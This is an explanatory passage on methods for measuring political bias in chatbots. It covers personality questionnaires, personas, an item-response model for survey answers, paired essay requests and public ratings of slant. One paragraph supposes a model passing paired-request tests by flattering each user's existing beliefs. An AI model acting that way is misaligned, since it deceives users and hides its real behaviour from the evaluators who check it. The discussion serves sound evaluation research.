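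Personality tests raise the same problem. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave 244 models a questionnaire on the Big Five, a standard set of broad human personality traits. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits were so closely correlated (at least 0.92) that they were nearly indistinguishable. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the scores don't measure anything equivalent to human personality. PCT scores separate models much better. Sakhawat and colleagues found that differences between models explained 90 percent of the variance in economic scores over repeated runs. But the PCT's two axes are also closely linked, as the four personality traits were.

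Others argue that a model has no single position because it can adopt so many. Gemma 3 12B could answer as a Marxist or as a supporter of laissez-faire, and it isn't obvious why its score without a persona should count as its real view. Jung and colleagues describe this as an unsolved methodological problem, since researchers disagree on whether to treat a model as one person or as a population. Researchers who treat it as a population use personas to create its members, so their results depend on which personas they pick.

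A model can adopt many personas, which is a good reason not to speak of its convictions. It is a weaker reason not to measure the default, because many users never assign a persona and so get the default. However, a chatbot may adapt to what it knows about a user, so the default describes its behaviour towards new users better than towards someone it has talked to for months.

### Other ways to measure political bias

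The two-stage model by Wachter and colleagues belongs to item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Its second stage, which estimates the lean after the first has dealt with refusals, lets the data decide how much each proposition reveals. For two neighbouring answers $j$ and $j+1$ to proposition $i$, such a model takes the probability of the more right-wing one to be

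$$P(j+1 \mid j \text{ or } j+1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_{ij})}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's position from left to right, $\beta_{ij}$ is the position at which the two answers are equally likely, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the proposition separates left from right. If $\alpha_i$ is 2, moving a model from one unit below $\beta_{ij}$ to one unit above it raises the probability of the more right-wing answer from 12 to 88 percent. If $\alpha_i$ is 0.5, the same move raises it only from 38 to 62 percent, so the answer is weak evidence of anyone's politics. Each pair of neighbouring answers has its own $\beta_{ij}$, so "agree" doesn't have to be equally far from "strongly agree" and from "disagree".

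These estimates require respondents whose politics are known. Wachter and colleagues created theirs by training liberal and conservative versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model. The 630 answers to each proposition came from only six models, which answered 105 times each, so the estimates show which propositions separate these particular models.

The researchers also influenced the scale through their choice of training text and instructions. They told the conservative versions to stand for individual responsibility, family values, limited government and patriotism, which describes one kind of conservative better than others. Eight experts and peers reviewed the propositions, but the researchers checked the political lean of the trained models' answers themselves, knowing which model had written each one.

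Paired requests measure whether a model treats the two sides equally. A researcher might ask for one essay supporting a Democratic tax plan and another supporting a Republican one, then compare their quality. Suppose a grader gives the first essay 4.5 out of 5 and the second 3.5, because the model added warnings to the second and left out the best arguments. The average difference over many such pairs shows which side gets better help.

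Anthropic's 2025 test of Claude uses pairs of this kind. OpenAI's test takes a similar approach, phrasing each topic in both liberal and conservative ways.

A model can do well on paired requests by flattering users. If it argues enthusiastically for whatever each user already believes, the two essays will be equally good and the average difference will be zero. OpenAI's test partly guards against this, because its grader checks each reply for one-sided coverage.

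The pairs also have to be equivalent. If the evidence favours one side of a dispute, a model that follows the evidence will write a weaker essay for the other side, and the test will count this as bias. Whoever writes the pairs decides which disputes have two reasonable sides. OpenAI wrote the pairs used to test its own models, defined the faults and supplied the grading model. The grader may have a political lean, especially if it comes from the same company as the model it grades, and may then miss slanted wording. Graders from several developers and a sample of human ratings would help to detect this.

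Researchers can also show chatbots' answers to ordinary people and ask how slanted they seem, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did with Americans in 2025. The public, rather than a developer or test author, then judges the slant. People also judge whole answers, including tone and omissions, which a forced choice between four options can't capture.

However, such ratings measure perceived slant. Readers may think an answer is biased because it contradicts a false belief of theirs, or fail to notice that it omits an important argument they have never heard. The result also depends on who the raters are. If Republicans see more left-wing slant than Democrats do, a sample with more Republicans will make the same answers look further left. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting each party's ratings separately. An answer that both groups consider slanted in the same direction is much stronger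 evidence of bias than one that only the opposing party's supporters consider slanted.
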